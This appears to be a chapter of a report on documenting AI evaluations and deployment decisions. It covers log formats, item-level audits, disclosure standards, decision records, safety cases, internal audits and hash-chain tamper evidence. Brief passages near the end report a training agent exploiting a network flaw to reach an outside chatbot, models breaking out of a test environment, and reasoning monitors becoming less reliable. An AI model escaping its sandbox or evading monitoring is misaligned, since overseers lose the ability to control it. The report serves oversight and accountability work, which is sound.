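The format requires only a few fields, because a stricter one would exclude most existing results. It puts more emphasis on recording what a score means. A score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language where lower is better, but poor on most coding tests. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is even more confusing. It equals *e*^(*L*/*N*), where *L* is the model's total prediction error and *N* is the length of the text. For the same predictions on one standard text, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 if *N* counts tokens (words or pieces of words) and 8.79 if it counts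 whole words.

Converting old logs to the new format can introduce errors. If a log from lm-eval-harness, a popular test program, has no numeric score for a question, the converter records a zero and marks the answer wrong. If ten of 100 questions crashed and the model answered 54 of the other 90 correctly, this rule would give a score of 54%, compared with 60% if the crashed questions were excluded. Contributors can still record what happened in the format's field for errors such as timeouts and refusals.

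Under the project's rules, nobody can edit or delete a record once the maintainers accept it. A contributor who finds a mistake adds a new record and links it to the old one. If the whole record was an error, the maintainers mark it as retracted but keep it, so that others can still check analyses that used it. OpenAI's changes to the scores on its Astra page would have been much easier to follow under such a system. When two valid tests give different results, as with LLaMA, the database keeps both.

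The public record contains only what people submit. A company that ran five versions of a test and submitted one could have a flawless record of that version, while the other four would not appear at all.

### What test software already logs

Much of this information exists before anyone fills in a form. Inspect, an open-source test program from the UK AI Security Institute, writes a log with six main parts:

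- the task, dataset, model, settings and software versions
- the plan, meaning the steps the software takes the model through
- the overall scores
- start times and counts
- a trace of each question, including messages and tool calls
- the combined score for each question, for tests that allow several attempts

A reviewer with the traces could recalculate a "best of five" result as an average. The log can also hold the automated grader's instructions, the limits on an agent, and full error messages.

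An evaluator who uses Inspect and publishes only a final score is therefore withholding most of a record that already exists. There may be good reasons to withhold some of it, since transcripts from a weapons test could help an attacker and published questions may end up in training data. Those reasons do not normally justify withholding the temperature setting or the software version.

### What item-level records revealed about old tests

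Batzner and colleagues re-ran 14 tests from HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, on three small open models and compared their results with the official ones question by question. They could match the questions for 39 of the 42 model-test pairs.

The three failures all involved Entity-Matching, where a model judges whether two product listings describe the same item. The old and new runs each had 1,000 questions with the same numbering, but none of the questions were the same. A data-handling library had changed its row order between versions, so the same random seed picked different products. Anyone who matched answers by question number would have compared unrelated questions. Batzner and colleagues noticed because their format identifies each question by a code calculated from its text and reference answer.

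On a test of logical reasoning, the official record showed a score of zero for Pythia-6.9B, with every answer blank. The model had answered, but it began each answer with a line break, which the software treated as the signal to stop, so the software graded an empty string. A similar fault in a weapons-related evaluation could make a dangerous model appear safe. The item-level record showed that the answers were blank, but the researchers needed HELM's lower-level files to find out why.

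Disagreement between two runs isn't always a sign of a fault. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the old and new scores matched about 92% of the time for each model. WikiFact uses a high temperature, so the answers vary. If a model has a chance *p* of getting a question right, two independent runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 50% for *p* = 0.5 and 82% for *p* = 0.1 or 0.9. Over a whole test, the expected agreement is

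*p̄*² + (1 − *p̄*)² + 2Var(*p*),

where *p̄* is the average chance of success and Var(*p*) measures how much that chance varies between questions. Suppose half the questions have *p* = 0.1 and half have *p* = 0.9. The average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, so the two runs should agree 50% + 32% = 82% of the time. A reviewer should work out roughly how much agreement to expect before she concludes that something went wrong. (The WikiFact comparison was not quite fair, because the official log stored one answer per question and the new run stored five.)

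Checking every published result this way would be expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that redoing the runs in their database would cost about $220,000 to $370,000 at realistic prices, excluding agent tests and repeated runs.

### Tracing a headline number to a metric

Evaluation Cards is a website launched in 2026 that combines Every Eval Ever's results with descriptions of the benchmarks. It traces each score through five levels. Reuel and colleagues illustrate them with the claim that OpenAI's GPT-5 "achieves 0.994 on MATH":

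| Level | Meaning | In this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection of benchmarks, if the result belongs to one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

A reader who follows the path learns that "MATH" here means MATH-500, that the score comes from a collection run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, and that 0.994 is the share of correct answers. The reader can then look for other measurements of the same thing. LLM Stats, another site that publishes scores, lists GPT-5 at only 84.7% on MATH-500.

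The path describes the test but not how the evaluators ran the model, so a reader also needs the settings. Reuel and colleagues elsewhere give Artificial Analysis's score for GPT-5 on MATH-500 as 98.9%, half a percentage point below the figure in their example. The two numbers may come from different settings of GPT-5, which the five levels would not distinguish. The gap can be far larger for agents. According to results in Every Eval Ever, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, with one scaffold and 42.2% with another.

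Composite scores can also lead people to count the same evidence twice. One HELM record for GPT-4o contains an average of 0.634 and five separate test scores, including 0.713 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Evaluation Cards labels the average as a summary and leaves it out of wider calculations.

The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* describes a site that never estimates a missing score and shows missing fields alongside completed ones. If a developer and an outside tester have both reported a result, the site shows the two in separate rows.

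### An audit of 102,000 results

Reuel and colleagues used this system to audit about 102,000 public results from 30 organisations, covering some 5,800 models and 635 benchmarks. Their program first had to recognise different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". When they checked 200 examples of each kind by hand, the program was right for 98% of models and 87% of metrics, but only 77% of benchmarks.

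| What they checked | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Basic settings for repeating the test | 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one |
| Documentation of each benchmark, across 28 fields | Median of 10.7% complete |
| Number of parties reporting each model on each benchmark | Only one for 98.2% |
| Agreement, where several organisations reported the same metric | 51.9% of groups differed by more than 5% of the scale |

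The standard for the first row was lenient. An ordinary result passed if its record included the temperature and the maximum length of the model's output. Records of agent tests also had to include the test software, the plan and the limits on the agent, and none included the plan or the limits.

Some of these gaps probably arose when people copied results into the database. A converter that reads a leaderboard or a table of scores may miss a temperature given in an appendix. A few big sources can also dominate the figures. In Every Eval Ever, only 2% of results include the hosting service, but the average is 27% if each of the 31 formats counts equally. By that second measure, the average for temperature is 23%, which is still poor.

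For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, while developers' records contained 0.0%. Reuel and colleagues conclude that missing settings are a more severe problem when developers report their own results. They may be right, but a figure of exactly zero could also mean that the database took developers' scores from pages that listed no settings.

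The median of 10.7% for documentation equals three of the 28 fields. The system fills most of the others from descriptions that another AI program generates, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete. The median therefore probably depends more on how many descriptions the program had generated than on how well the benchmarks' creators had documented them. No benchmark's record included a link to a preregistered plan or a note on whether anyone still maintains the benchmark.

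The finding that 98.2% of pairs had a single reporter also depends on what people had submitted. But even if the true figure were 90%, most published scores would have no second measurement to check them against. Results reported only by the developer were most common for agent tests, at 15%, and rare for safety tests, at under 1%. The low figure for safety tests offers limited reassurance, because many of the tests companies use to decide on a release are private and may never enter such a database.

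The 51.9% comes from only 181 groups of results, selected mostly by which models and tests happened to interest several organisations, so it can't be applied to all published scores. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a 50-question test, a difference of three questions exceeds it. Some of the larger gaps may come from different models being recorded under the same name. Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact, a British research organisation, reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, and the two may have tested different ones. If so, neither score was wrong, but the recorded model name was not precise enough to show the difference.

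### Model reports from spring 2025

For tests of dangerous capabilities, the closest thing to an audit is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. Taking the best example of each practice from any of the three reports, the researchers found that eight of 23 criteria were fully met and another eight were partly met. No report met the other seven.

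No single report came close to that combined standard. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report.

Some omissions would have been easy to fix. All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google DeepMind's left out human scores and the other two left out confidence intervals. Anthropic could also have included one question, with the sensitive details removed, from its private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions". Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the test required a model to recall facts or to plan.

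None of the reports stated what results would have disproved its conclusions. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but neither company explained what combination of results would have led it to assign a higher risk level.

The comparison involved some judgement. Two analysts assessed most of the tests separately, met with the third author to resolve disagreements, and invited the companies to comment. All three authors had also helped to write STREAM, so they had an interest in showing it was useful. On the other hand, they chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, and those from other companies may well have done worse. STREAM appeared only in August 2025, so none of the three companies could have used the finished standard.

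These results are now out of date. The authors thought reports were becoming more detailed, but nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for reports from 2026. At least one of those reports, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, still omits which expert ratings would have reversed its conclusion.

The closest recent assessment, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), grades companies' safety practices rather than the completeness of their reports. It credits Anthropic with solid tests of automated research and scheming, and recommends that the company replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, a change that would not ensure complete reporting.

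### Transparency across whole companies

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers much more than evaluations. It scores developers on 100 indicators, including what they disclose about training data, computing power and how people use their models. In the most recent edition, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

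The average score was 58 in 2024, and the team's paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports a fall to 40 (the website's figure differs by one point). But the team had changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions this change, though its title presents the fall as real. Part of the fall probably is real, since Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral dropped by 37 points, and declines that large shouldn't be attributed to the new indicators without further evidence. As when replacing a saturated test, scoring the same companies on both the old and new indicators would show how much of the fall came from the change.

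The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%. For six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, Stanford CRFM collected the information itself, with help from an AI agent. For these companies, a missing point could mean either that the company hadn't published the information or that the team hadn't found it.

The total score is a weak guide to a company's evaluation records because it also counts other information. OpenAI and Google, for example, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Those details matter for other reasons, but the reviewer could check how a test score led to a release decision without them.

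### Complete reports of poor tests

Suppose the invented company replaced its 100 laboratory questions with a quiz on the names of viruses. It could satisfy most of STREAM's criteria by publishing a sample question, the grading method, a human baseline, every setting and the results of five runs with confidence intervals. But the score would provide almost no evidence of whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen. STREAM's criteria include explaining how the test relates to a threat. An expert might notice the weakness from that explanation, but the company would still get credit for clearly explaining a bad choice.

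Counting fields also treats them all as equally important. Reuel and colleagues average their 28 fields without weighting them, so a missing note on whether anyone still maintains a benchmark lowers the score as much as a missing scoring rule. They warn that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, which is partly why they avoid grades and pass marks.

A low count can also mislead, because a company may keep excellent records and publish few of them. Evaluation Cards deliberately leaves out pilot runs, commitments made before a test and changes made during it, because published sources rarely cover them. The reviewer would have to ask the company for those records.

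## Recording the deployment decision

Someone at the company has to weigh a model's score of 54 against everything else they know and decide whether to release it. If the reviewer can't find a record of that step, she can't check the decision, even though she can check the test.

### From a score to an approval

OpenAI's published policies leave room for considerable judgement between a score and a release. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, the company sets score levels in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff then consider other evidence, such as outside evaluations and red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous help out of the model. The finding on whether the model has reached the threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", not just the score.

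OpenAI records the finding in a Capabilities Report and covers the protections around the model in a separate Safeguards Report. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads both reports, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

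OpenAI's Astra model went through this process in 2026. OpenAI first said that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that further tests had convinced it that the model did. Astra could still be released, but it needed stronger safeguards. Deciding whether those safeguards were good enough took a second judgement, because the framework asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The reviewer therefore needs to know why the company thought the model had the capability and why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

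### What the record should contain

Suppose the invented company tested a snapshot of its model on 20 February, finished training in late March and released the final version in April. Its decision record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model approved | Final version of 27 March, with the checksum of its weights |
| Scope | Public chat product, adults only |
| Evidence | Virology test of 20 February (54 of 100), with a link to the run log |
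| Decision rule | Fewer than 60 correct: release without filters. The rule applies to the score itself, not to the top of its confidence interval |
| Exception | The test covered an earlier snapshot. The team must test the final version by 30 April |
| Condition | If the final version scores 60 or more, the company adds filters the same day |
| Dissent | One evaluator wanted filters now, because the 95% interval runs up to 64. The approver replied that the company had chosen its reading of the rule before the test |
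| Time for reading | Results arrived at 17:00 on 31 March; approval came at 10:00 on 2 April |
| Approver | The chief product officer, by name |
| Approval lapses if | Someone finds prompts that raise the score to 60, or the company connects the model to laboratory equipment |

The checksum lets a reviewer confirm which version the company approved. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that auditors use cryptographic checks to confirm that the version a company tested is the one it deployed. Here the two wouldn't match, but the entry under "Exception" would show the reviewer that the company had noticed this and planned a second test. She could ask to see the result.

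An exception without an end date can easily become permanent, especially after a launch, when the team has moved on to the next model. The date only helps if somebody checks on 30 April whether the test took place, so the entry should also name who will check.

The last row follows a practice OpenAI describes. When the company accepts a risk, it writes down its justification, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. These conditions are easier to agree on before release, because acting on them afterwards would mean changing a product people already use.

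Some conditions depend on how people behave, so the company also has to collect evidence about their behavior. Ojewale and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a hospital group that approves an AI assistant for drafting doctors' notes on the condition that doctors check and edit every draft. Months later, the group finds that some patients' follow-up care was late. To learn whether its condition held, the group would need to know how often doctors accepted drafts almost unchanged.

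The approver in the invented case had 41 hours with the results, which doesn't prove that she read them. But if they had arrived an hour before the launch, her approval would have added little to the evaluators' opinion. The record should also show whether she received the full results or a two-page summary.

Her job title matters because a chief product officer has an interest in launching on time, and because it lets a reviewer check whether she had the authority to approve the release. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) gives outside assessors a chart for this kind of question, showing how involved each group of people should be at each stage of a system's life.

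### The legal risk of candid records

A company's lawyers may not like the row for dissent, because if the model later helps someone cause harm, a plaintiff could show a court that one of the company's evaluators had asked for filters. Staff who expect this may stop writing their concerns down, or make them too vague to act on. The record would then be less informative than an ordinary email. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that incident records and internal communications can contain material that would be "highly damaging if exposed", although they are not writing specifically about lawsuits.

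Leaving dissent out of the record doesn't remove the risk, though. The evaluator may still testify about the disagreement, and her messages to colleagues may still exist, but the company would have no record from the time explaining why the approver disagreed with her. In the invented record, a court would see the objection and the answer together. That helps a company more if its answer was good, so a company whose decision was poorly justified still has the most reason to leave dissent out.

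Restricting access is a partial remedy. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving each auditor only the access their role requires, and showing the most sensitive technical material in a secure environment where nobody can copy it. These measures reduce the risk of leaks, but they wouldn't necessarily stop a court from ordering the company to hand over the records.

There is little evidence on how much records discourage candour. Ojewale and colleagues list field experiments on whether audits change behaviour as future work. Gomez and colleagues describe one company that shared sensitive material voluntarily. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, Anthropic provided written answers, interviews and responses to a structured checklist. But Anthropic knew that METR would read those answers, so the case is weak evidence of what staff write during a dispute over a launch.

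Companies can reduce the problem by asking for dissent in a fixed form that covers the claim in doubt, the evidence, what the objector wants done, and the approver's reply. An objection such as "The interval runs up to 64, so we should add filters" is much more useful to a reviewer than a guess about a colleague's motives, which is also more likely to be embarrassing in court.

### Approvals, waivers and attestations

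A decision record kept in a separate folder can lose touch with the system it describes. An engineer may change the model's settings in May without knowing that the April approval depended on them. Ojewale and colleagues therefore put human decisions and technical events in the same tamper-evident log. Software adds technical events automatically, for example when an evaluation finishes or a new configuration goes live. People add three kinds of entry:

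| Entry | What it records | Example from the invented company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | Permission to use a dataset, deploy a version or widen a release | The release on 2 April |
| Risk waiver | A departure from a standard control, limited in time or scope | Testing the final version after its release |
| Attestation | A statement that someone vouches for, such as that an evaluation is complete | "We ran all 100 questions and discarded no runs" |

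Each entry lists its owner, a reason or statement, any limits (such as the countries or user groups covered), and links to supporting documents. It also includes the identifiers of the relevant model, dataset or deployment, so that searching for a model's identifier brings up its test results, its approval and every place where it runs.

Separating approvals from attestations helps a reviewer direct her questions to the right person. The chief product officer is accountable for the decision to release, while the head of the evaluation team is accountable for the statement that nobody discarded any runs. If that statement is false, the approver may have made a reasonable decision based on false information.

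Software can also enforce simple rules on the log. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that high-risk systems could require an approval covering a deployment before it can finish. If engineers at the invented company tried to put the model into an app for teenagers, the software would block the deployment because the April approval covered only adults. But it couldn't check whether anyone had thought carefully before giving a valid approval.

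The researchers also built a small open-source program that prompts staff for each field. A settings file determines which fields are required. The standard fields do not include dissent or the time allowed for reading, so a company that wanted to record these would have to add them.

### From a complaint back to the approval

An investigator would use such a log in the hypothetical case described earlier, in which a bank's chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The inquiry starts when a loan officer passes on the customer's complaint.

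Ojewale and colleagues describe which entries the bank would consult. Starting from the date of the conversation, an investigator could work backwards:

1. Deployment and rollout entries show which version was live and which customers could use it.
2. Configuration entries give the prompt templates, the settings that control the answers, and the links to the bank's product catalogue.
3. Approvals and waivers name the people who allowed the deployment and any later expansion, with their reasons and conditions.
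4. Evaluation entries record how well the model performed when the bank approved it.
5. Training entries identify the customer-service transcripts and mortgage policies used to adapt the model, and lead back to the committee that approved their use.

Suppose the approval covered a trial with some of the bank's web customers, and a rollout entry shows that the bank extended the chatbot to everyone three weeks later without a new approval. The investigator has found a breach of the bank's rules and knows whom to ask about it. She still doesn't know why the customer got bad advice, because customers in the trial may have received the same advice.

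Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events, but not which event caused another. If the bank changed a prompt template on Monday and the customer got bad advice on Tuesday, the change is an obvious possible cause. But the training data may have contained old eligibility rules, or the customer may have misstated his income.

The bank would need an experiment to find the cause, and it can run one because the log identifies both templates and the other settings. It could put the customer's questions to the same model 50 times with each template. If the unsuitable product came up 20 times with the new template and four times with the old one, the change clearly made bad advice more likely. This customer might still have received the same answer under the old template.

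The experiment also requires the text of the conversation. To protect privacy, the log may hold only a summary and a hash, a digital fingerprint of the text. The hash can confirm that a saved copy is genuine, but nobody can recover deleted text from it. Gomez and colleagues describe this problem in an invented audit finding, where a company had deleted data under its normal schedule before investigators needed it. In the bank's case, the complaint arrives months after the deployment, so a 30-day retention period might be too short.

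An incident at OpenAI shows the value and limits of a precise timeline. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, automated monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours later. These times show that most of the delay came after detection, but not whether the person was unsure how serious the problem was, lacked the authority to stop the job, or had some other reason to wait.

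### Safety cases

An audit trail shows which evidence existed when someone approved a release, but not how that evidence supports the conclusion that the release was safe. A safety case shows this through a structured argument that breaks the conclusion into smaller claims and links each to its evidence. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a developer's safety framework is a policy for the whole organisation, whereas a safety case assesses one system.

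The invented company might argue that releasing its model without filters adds very little to the risk that a novice makes a pathogen:

| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tested snapshot can't give novices real help | 54 of 100, against a cut-off of 60 | The 95% interval runs up to 64 |
| The evaluators drew out its best performance | They tried several prompts and tools | Nobody tried further training |
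| The final version is no more capable | The last weeks of training covered other subjects | No test until 30 April |

All three claims have to hold. If the company is 90% sure of each, and its doubts about them are independent, it should be only about 73% sure of all three (0.9³). An approver who read three reassuring reports one after the other could easily miss this. An approver using the table can also see that the third claim hasn't been tested, and might decide to wait for a test.

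*Safety cases for frontier AI* argues that writing out the argument helps developers and outsiders find such weaknesses. But a neat structure can also make thin evidence look stronger, and the people who write a safety case often want the release to go ahead. The case therefore needs a reader whose job is to challenge it, and the decision record should include that reader's objections.

OpenAI said in autumn 2026 that it was working towards safety cases, after its models had broken out of a test environment that summer. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it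 hard to be as rigorous as aviation.

凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes a process in which several senior people, such as a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to take it seriously but also a reason to make it look stronger than it is. A reviewer who doesn't veto the run may be satisfied with the safety case, or may not want to be the one person who stopped the run, so each reviewer should write down their view.

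Under the guidelines, if a model turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it doesn't behave as its developers intended, the company should also be able to trace every later use of it, such as writing training data or grading other models. Otherwise its faults could spread to models that passed their own tests.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained how the company manages risk at each stage from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. A safety case could supply the argument for each review.

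Each move needs a new argument because the protections change. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff use the model in their work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. A claim that the model can't get online could support most of a safety case for the research stage but would be false once staff use the model. A reviewer should therefore expect a separate decision record for each stage. The Safety Advisory Group doesn't necessarily check every decision, so each record should also state whether the group checked that decision.

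### Choices that look like methods

Some of the most important decisions never reach an approver because they look like technical details. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. The model refuses some dangerous requests, and a refusal in a capability test doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, a choice that risks overstating what the model can do but makes the test less likely to miss a danger.

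The way a company counts refusals can reverse its deployment decision. The model in the earlier example, which refused 30 of 100 questions, scores 50% if refusals count as failures, 71% if they are left out and 80% under OpenAI's rule. If deployment required a score below 60%, the company would clear the model only if it counted refusals as failures.

Martino Lena gives two other examples. OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become less reliable but released the model, relying mainly on its alignment and saying it would accept no further loss of reliability. Anthropic didn't give the UK AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, then days later committed to hosting outside evaluators. Martino Lena thinks all these decisions may be defensible, but objects that nothing forces the companies to present them as decisions.

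Under the proposal, the EU's AI Office would publish a list of the points in a model's life where companies can't avoid value judgements. Each company would state what it decided at each point and on what principles. The office wouldn't prescribe these decisions, but it could compare companies and question the outliers. A decision record could do this in one line, such as "We count refusals as successes because we would rather add unnecessary filters than miss a dangerous model".

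People will disagree about what belongs on the list. The temperature setting, for example, is usually a technical choice, but it could hide a danger if it lowered the score. Companies may also respond with stock phrases. Even then, a fixed list would make it harder to omit a subject altogether, and the office could start with choices that companies have already disclosed.

### Auditing decisions, and what it costs

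Internal auditors are people who check how well an organisation controls its risks and who report directly to its board. They may be staff or contractors, and are already standard in banks and listed companies. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI developers should have them too. Their suggested checks include:

- comparing actual deployment decisions with the company's stated numerical thresholds, and listing breaches and exceptions
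- finding any deployment that went ahead despite a documented safety concern that nobody had resolved, or despite dissent
- finding cases where the safety framework stopped or substantially changed a decision

In the invented case, the first check would show that 54 was below the cut-off and reveal the exception for the final version. The third check is harder to interpret. If a framework has never changed a decision in 20 releases, the models may all have been safe, or the company may have treated the framework as paperwork. The auditors would need to interview staff to find out which.

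A company's decision process can also look correct on paper while its technical controls fail. Gomez and colleagues point to the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and written incident policies before its 2017 data breach but left known weaknesses unpatched. Similarly, comparing 54 with 60 doesn't show that the virology test was any good. The paper therefore recommends auditing models and technical systems as well as decisions. It favours an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists.

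Developers may object that all this slows releases, and the paper's figures partly support that objection. The paper cites a major model release about every 110 days. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, roughly 40–50% of that time, and a sample audit plan allots 100 days to evaluating cyberattack capabilities alone. If the company had to finish such work before every launch, it would have to release models less often or hire many more auditors.

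Audits of decisions should cause much less delay than audits of the models themselves. Gomez and colleagues rate decision audits as low in cost and friction, since they consist mostly of interviews and reading, and rate model audits as high in both. They based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement. Oversight arrangements also change more slowly than models, so auditors could review decisions once a year without having to hold up each release.

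Writing the records should take even less time. Ojewale and colleagues connect their program to a training script with a few lines of code and describe the extra effort as modest, though they report no timings. People have to write the reasons for an approval and answer dissenting evaluators themselves, which probably takes longer than the logging. Allowing time to read the results deliberately delays the release, but 41 hours is less than 2% of a 110-day release cycle.

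## Making records hard to alter unnoticed

The invented company writes its own decision record and keeps it on its own computers. If its model later helps someone cause harm, the company or any employee named in the record could gain from changing it. Suppose the model scored 64 against the cut-off of 60, and an executive approved the release without filters anyway. Two years later, just before the reviewer arrives, somebody with access to the log changes 64 to 54. The reviewer would then wrongly conclude that the company had followed its own rule.

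Cryptography can let an outsider detect edits to an evaluation record, though it can't prevent them. Passwords offer little protection, because the people with the strongest motive to alter the record may also control the passwords.

### A chain of three entries

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, often called a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

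In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*entry*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed word instead. The company's chain might look like this, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters:

| Entry | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
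| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 January: cut-off set at 60 | START | 7c1e |
| 20 February: 64 of 100 correct | 7c1e | b04d |
| 2 April: release without filters approved | b04d | 93fa |

Somebody now changes 64 to 54 in the February entry. A checker who recalculates that entry's fingerprint gets, say, 2e87 instead of b04d, so she knows the entry has changed. If the editor also replaces b04d with 2e87 in that row, the April entry still lists b04d as the previous fingerprint. If he corrects that too, recalculating the April entry's own fingerprint no longer gives 93fa. To hide one edit, he has to recalculate every fingerprint from the February entry to the end of the chain.

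Unfortunately, that is easy, because a laptop can recalculate a million short entries in seconds and produce a consistent chain in which the model scored 54. The keeper can also delete the April approval, because the first two entries still match each other and nothing in them shows that a third existed. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay a chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated it, but this detects tampering by the chain's own keeper only if the auditor already knows how the chain should end.

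Someone outside the company therefore has to hold the latest fingerprint. If the company sent 93fa to an outside auditor on 2 April, anyone who later rewrote the earlier entries would have to make the chain produce 93fa again at that point, which is not practically possible. The auditor stores only a few dozen characters and learns nothing about the test. Entries made after the last lodged fingerprint can still be changed unnoticed, so a company that lodges one every Friday can rewrite up to a week of its history. It makes sense to lodge one immediately after the events that someone would have most reason to falsify, such as a test result or an approval.

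### Signatures, timestamps and public logs

A digital signature shows who made an entry. The signer calculates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If only the executive holds her private key, a colleague can't forge her approval, and she will find it hard to deny having given it. Signatures help most when an outsider makes the entry, because a company that controls all the keys can alter the chain and sign it again. If a contractor ran the virology test and signed "64 of 100", the company couldn't produce a "54 of 100" signed by the contractor without the contractor's help.

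Signers can also write any date they like. To get a trusted timestamp, the company sends the record's fingerprint to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both together. This proves that the record existed by that time, though it could be much older.

The company could still keep two versions of its log and give its board a fingerprint of one and a regulator a fingerprint of the other. A public transparency log makes this harder because everyone can read the same list and its operator can only add to it. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

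Most transparency logs use a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs. With four entries, the log combines the fingerprints of entries 1 and 2, combines those of entries 3 and 4, and then combines the two results into a single fingerprint called the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the fingerprint of entry 4 and the combined fingerprint of entries 1 and 2. The checker uses these and entry 3 to recalculate the root, then compares the result with the published root.

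Each doubling of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof, so proving that one entry is among a million takes about 20 fingerprints (2²⁰ is about 1.05 million). SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte fingerprints, so the proof would be about 640 bytes. With a simple chain, the checker would have to work through every entry between that entry and the latest fingerprint. A second, similarly short proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

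The log's operator could still show different roots to different people. The board and the regulator can catch this, but only if someone compares the roots they received.

### Sealing a cut-off score

A company can use the same tools to show that it fixed a cut-off before a test without revealing the number, which might be sensitive. For example, it can file a fingerprint of the sentence "The cut-off for virology test 7 is 60 correct answers" in January and reveal the sentence after the test. Anyone can then recalculate the fingerprint and check that it matches the one timestamped in January.

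The sentence alone is too easy to guess. A test with 100 questions has only 101 possible scores, so an outsider who guessed the wording could try them all almost instantly. The company therefore adds a long random string *r* and lodges

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *sentence*).

It keeps *r* secret until it reveals the cut-off. With 128 random bits in *r*, an outsider would have far too many combinations to try.

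Sealing creates a new loophole, because the company could lodge three fingerprints in January, for cut-offs of 50, 60 and 70, and later reveal only the most convenient one. To prevent this, the register's operator has to either allow only one seal per test or require the company to open every seal by a set date. The sealed sentence should also include the rest of the decision rule.

The January timestamp also doesn't show that the test came later. The company could run the test on Monday, seal a cut-off that suits the result on Tuesday and log the result on Wednesday as if it were new. To rule this out, an outsider needs evidence of when the test took place.

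### A prototype that covers part of this

The open-source program by Ojewale and colleagues writes its log as a text file with one event per line. Each line has an identifier, a time, the details of the event, and the previous and current fingerprints. The program computes the fingerprints with SHA-256 and starts the chain with the word "GENESIS". A separate function replays the chain and reports how many events it checked and where it found the first mismatch. If somebody changed 64 to 54 and did nothing else, the function would point to the February entry.

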